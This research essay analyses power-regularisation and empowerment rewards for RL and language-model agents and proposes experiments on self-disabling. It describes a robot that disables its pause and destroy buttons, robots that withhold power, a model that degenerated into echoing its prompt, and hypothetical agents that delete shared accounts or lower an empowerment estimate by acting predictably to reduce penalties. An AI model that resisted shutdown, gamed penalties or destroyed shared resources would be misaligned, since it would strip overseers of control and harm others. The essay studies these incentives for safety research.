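Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalised each agent for its teammates' power over it. They were concerned that a team can depend on one member, who may then fail or turn hostile. They define agent j's power over agent i as the most that j could reduce i's expected total reward by changing a single action. In their simplest game, a risky move earns 3 but lets the other player cut that to 0, while a safe move earns 2. If the penalty has weight λ, the risky move is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent plays safe when λ is above 1/3.

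Their main experiments took place in a simulated kitchen. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot in the middle of the room, and each has a private pot further away. They make the most soup if one of them uses the shared pot, but the other can then ruin that soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. In a second version of the kitchen, mixing ingredients causes an explosion that loses 100,000 points. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

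| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over each cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No penalty | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Ordinary | Penalty, λ = 0.25 | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosive | No penalty | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Explosive | Penalty, λ = 0.0001 | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

The penalised cooks earned about a tenth less reward but were much less exposed to each other's mistakes. Without the penalty, the figures for the explosive kitchen varied greatly between runs, partly because either cook might be the one who used the shared pot.

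The cooks could stand still but could not damage themselves, and Li and Dennis did not look for self-disabling. Their penalty can still favour a related behaviour, giving up on the task, because nobody has power over an agent that has nothing to lose. In a variant that trained too slowly to learn the task, the cooks earned 0 and had 0 power over each other. If the penalty weight λ were above about 1.2, both of the penalised cooks in the ordinary kitchen would have scored higher by making no soup than by cooking as they had learned. Cooks trained at that weight might instead have learned a safer way to cook.

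The kitchen did allow one irreversible act, since nobody can take an ingredient out of a pot. A cook could have spoiled the shared pot to stop the other cook from spoiling it later, much as the robot broke the vase. This would have gained little, because a cook gets the same protection by walking to the private pot.

### A robot rewarded for human power

In Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot's reward depends on how many different goals people could achieve, now and later. Unlike in the usual approach, the robot has no task of its own and incurs no penalty for its own options.

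For each goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates the probability V(s, g) that the person would achieve it from state s. This estimate allows for human mistakes and for what the robot itself will do. The person's power, in bits, is

W(s) = log₂ X(s), where X(s) = sum over goals g of V(s, g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 in their experiment, so that reliable choices count for more than gambles. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. At each step the robot then receives

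U(s) = −(sum over people of 1/X(s))^η

where η was 1.1 in the experiment. Since 1/X rises steeply as X gets small, the robot cannot make up for taking away one person's last choice between two options by giving more power to someone who already has such a choice.

Heitzig and Potham trained the robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from some of the squares. The human's goal could be any open square, and the robot did not know which one. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

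The description of this grid mentions no off-switch and no action by which the robot could damage itself. Once the robot had stepped aside, it may have had little left to contribute. It also chose its actions partly at random, so it could still move into the human's path by accident. A robot with an off-switch might have gained slightly by using it to prevent this.

Their other results are calculations for simple situations, including one in which the robot binds itself. The robot can do task A or task B, and the human wants one of them. If the robot picks a task itself, the human has 0 bits of power. If it plans to respond to two unlabelled buttons but keeps secret which button leads to which task, the human can only guess, so X = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, or −1 bit. The robot can also commit itself to doing A when the human presses one button and B when the human presses the other. A human who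 presses the right button 90 per cent of the time then has X = 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, or 0.7 bits. The robot therefore gives up its freedom to choose if the human presses the right button more than about 71 per cent of the time.

This incentive comes from a deliberate assumption by Heitzig and Potham. In the robot's model, the human expects the worst action that the robot's commitments still allow, so each commitment makes the modelled human more confident. They prove that if there is one human, and both human and robot are perfectly rational, the robot loses nothing by committing on its first move to a single policy for the rest of the game, which can include responding to the human's orders. But the proof assumes that the robot's model of the world is correct, and a robot that committed permanently based on a wrong model could not change course.

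### Pause and destroy buttons

In another calculation, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. With the robot running and both buttons disabled, the human has X = 100. Each working button adds 1, because the human can choose to press it. Without the robot's help, the human has only x, plus 1 for each button that still works. To keep the arithmetic simple, Heitzig and Potham set the robot's reward at each step to −1/X.

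Enabling the pause button therefore gains the robot 1/100 − 1/101, or about 0.0001 a step. Suppose the human pauses the robot on one step in a hundred and usually restarts it on the next. Each pause loses the robot 1/(x + 1) − 1/100. The gain and the loss balance when x is about 49, so the robot disables its pause button if its help more than roughly doubles X, adding more than about one bit of power. If the human pauses it on only one step in a thousand, the threshold for x falls to about 8.

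Heitzig and Potham put the threshold at about 1 for the one-in-a-hundred case, and conclude that the robot would disable both buttons only if the human had very little power without it. Their formula seems to leave out the chance that the human destroys the robot while it is running, which makes enabling both buttons look much better than it is. Including that chance in their model gives a threshold of 49.

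The robot is even less willing to enable the destroy button, since destruction permanently ends its help. If the human has a one in a thousand chance of pressing the button at each step, the robot enables it only when x is at least 92. If the chance is one in a hundred, the robot never enables it. The robot estimates x using its own model, so a robot that overestimates its help would disable its off-switch when people had the most reason to use it.

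The robot also interferes when people want to limit themselves. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. With γ = 0.99 and X = 100, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at each step is below about one in a million. The robot would also ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, twice in their example of a patient human who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time.

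This reward does not stop the robot from gathering power for itself. In one example, the robot opens a series of boxes, each containing some switches that people can read and more that only the robot can read. It hands over the switches people can read and keeps the rest, because handing those over would delay opening the next box.

### Language-model agents

A language model agent acts by writing text, which may include commands to browse the web or use other software. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for measuring the empowerment of such agents without counting states. A network is trained on records of what an agent did and what happened later, and it estimates how much knowing the agent's action improves predictions of later states.

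In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although empowerment cannot. Song and colleagues suggest that the measure could help people notice when an agent gains more access than they intended.

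These experiments measured empowerment but did not penalise it. If a designer subtracted it from an agent's reward, the agent would have a reason not to log in, which may be what the designer wants. But the estimate reflects the influence the agent actually exerts, so the agent could also lower it by behaving more predictably while keeping all its access. In a small grid world, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut the estimate from 0.19 bits to 0.01 bits. Under such a penalty, the easiest way for a language model to disable itself might be to stop reasoning step by step.

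The measure has other faults that would also affect a penalty based on it. In a simulated retail job where every model failed almost all the tasks, smaller models scored higher on the measure because they invented many different invalid commands. A penalty based on those scores would fall most heavily on the least capable agents.

Two other projects concern the user's power. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They cut human-written programs at random points, used a language model to judge how predictable each continuation was, and trained the assistant on the longest stretch that stayed above a set probability. In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative, even though it made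 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The assistant learned when to stop from examples, with no penalty on its own abilities. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support their users' agency, for instance by guiding a student without giving away the answer. Neither project gave a model a way or a reason to disable itself.

The closest case to self-disabling in a language model arose from penalties unrelated to power. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model penalised separately for repetitive, uniform, echoed and empty responses. The combined penalties outweighed the rewards for good writing, and the model fell back on repeating its prompt and then any familiar text, despite the penalty for echoing. The researchers cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent to restore the balance. They conclude that the model had learned to treat any creativity as a risk. This shows that training can push a language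 model into doing almost nothing useful, but the model did not remove any of its own abilities.

### An experiment that would look for self-disabling

A direct test needs an agent that can disable itself and a penalty that should give it an incentive to do so. Suppose a robot patrols a grid whose edges wrap around, so every square has the same number of exits. It can move in four directions or stay put, and it earns 0.1 for every move. A level penalty applies to its one-step empowerment, which depends only on the squares it could occupy after one step. There are five, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Taking a sixth action three times in a row permanently jams its wheels.

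With γ = 0.99, the robot should jam its wheels if λ is above about 0.044 per bit and keep them working if λ is below that. None of the change penalties gives it a reason to jam them at any weight. The experimenter would train robots at several values of λ on either side of 0.044 and count how many jammed their wheels.

The jam requires three presses in a row because a robot that starts by choosing among six actions at random would trigger a single-press jam after about six steps and learn little about patrolling. Three presses in a row would take about 258 steps on average. The experimenter should also train some robots under a penalty calculated as though the wheels still worked. If those robots jam their wheels too, they are not doing it to reduce the penalty.

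To measure the harm, the experimenter could offer two ways of jamming the wheels. One takes four presses and affects nothing else, while the other takes three and brings down a shelf that other robots need. Both end the penalty, so a robot above the threshold should bring down the shelf to save one step.

A similar test would work for smaller restrictions, such as the one in Armstrong's grid with the red and blue buttons. The exact prediction there is that, at γ = 0.9, a robot will block its own move for 12 turns under the absolute penalty but not under the decrease-only penalty.

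An experimenter could give a language-model agent administrator access to a sealed-off copy of a company's computers and penalise it at every step for the number of systems it can change. The agent could give up access by handing back its own password or by deleting an account that other staff use. The experimenter would record which it chose, and whether it did so before finishing its work.

### Whether a trained agent would try to reduce its penalty

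All these predictions assume that an agent trained on a penalised reward will act to maximise that reward, an assumption Turner came to reject. Training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, so it may leave an agent with habits but no plan for reducing its penalty. If a robot never jammed its wheels during training, the algorithm never reinforced jamming, even if jamming would have earned a higher penalised reward.

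The SafeLife results give this objection some support. An agent that maximised the task reward would earn at least as much of it as one that also had to avoid a penalty. But in levels where new cells appeared at random, the penalised (AUP) agent earned 11 per cent more than the unpenalised one, so at least one of them was far from maximising its reward. The AUP agent may have learned only to keep away from green cells. Turner mostly tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, where such a habit would look the same as a plan to minimise the penalty.

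However, the objection rules out only self-disabling that the agent never tried in training. An agent that jams its wheels by accident and then receives smaller penalties will become more likely to jam them again, even without a plan. The language model that learned to echo its prompt may have learned this the same way. Training could also produce an agent that does plan, but for its own goals. Turner describes a scenario in which agents learn to value staying alive and gaining resources because these helped them complete their training tasks. Such an agent would not want to disable itself, but the penalty would not restrain its pursuit of power either.

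The patrol experiment could test whether the robot disables itself out of habit or by planning. After training, the experimenter would remove the jamming action and add a pit that would trap the robot just as permanently. A robot that had learned only the habit of jamming would have no reason to go near the pit, but one that used an accurate model of the floor to search for the plan with the highest penalised reward would drive into it.

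The objection does not apply to agents of this second kind, which search through plans and score them against an explicit formula. Most of the AUP agents in the 2019 grids worked this way. Heitzig and Potham also intend their reward for robots that plan with a model of the world, so their calculations about the pause button apply directly to such a robot. A planning agent can choose only from the plans it considers, and its model has to predict their effects correctly, but a more capable planner will usually do better at both.

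A language model could be exposed in the same way even if it isn't trying to reduce a penalty. Suppose it writes a hundred plans and a separate program runs the one with the highest score. One plan completes a task worth 1, keeps the agent's access and receives a penalty of 0.3, so it scores 0.7. Another completes the same task but also deletes a shared account, which lowers the penalty to 0.1 and raises the score to 0.9. The program runs the second plan, although the model may have included the deletion by chance.
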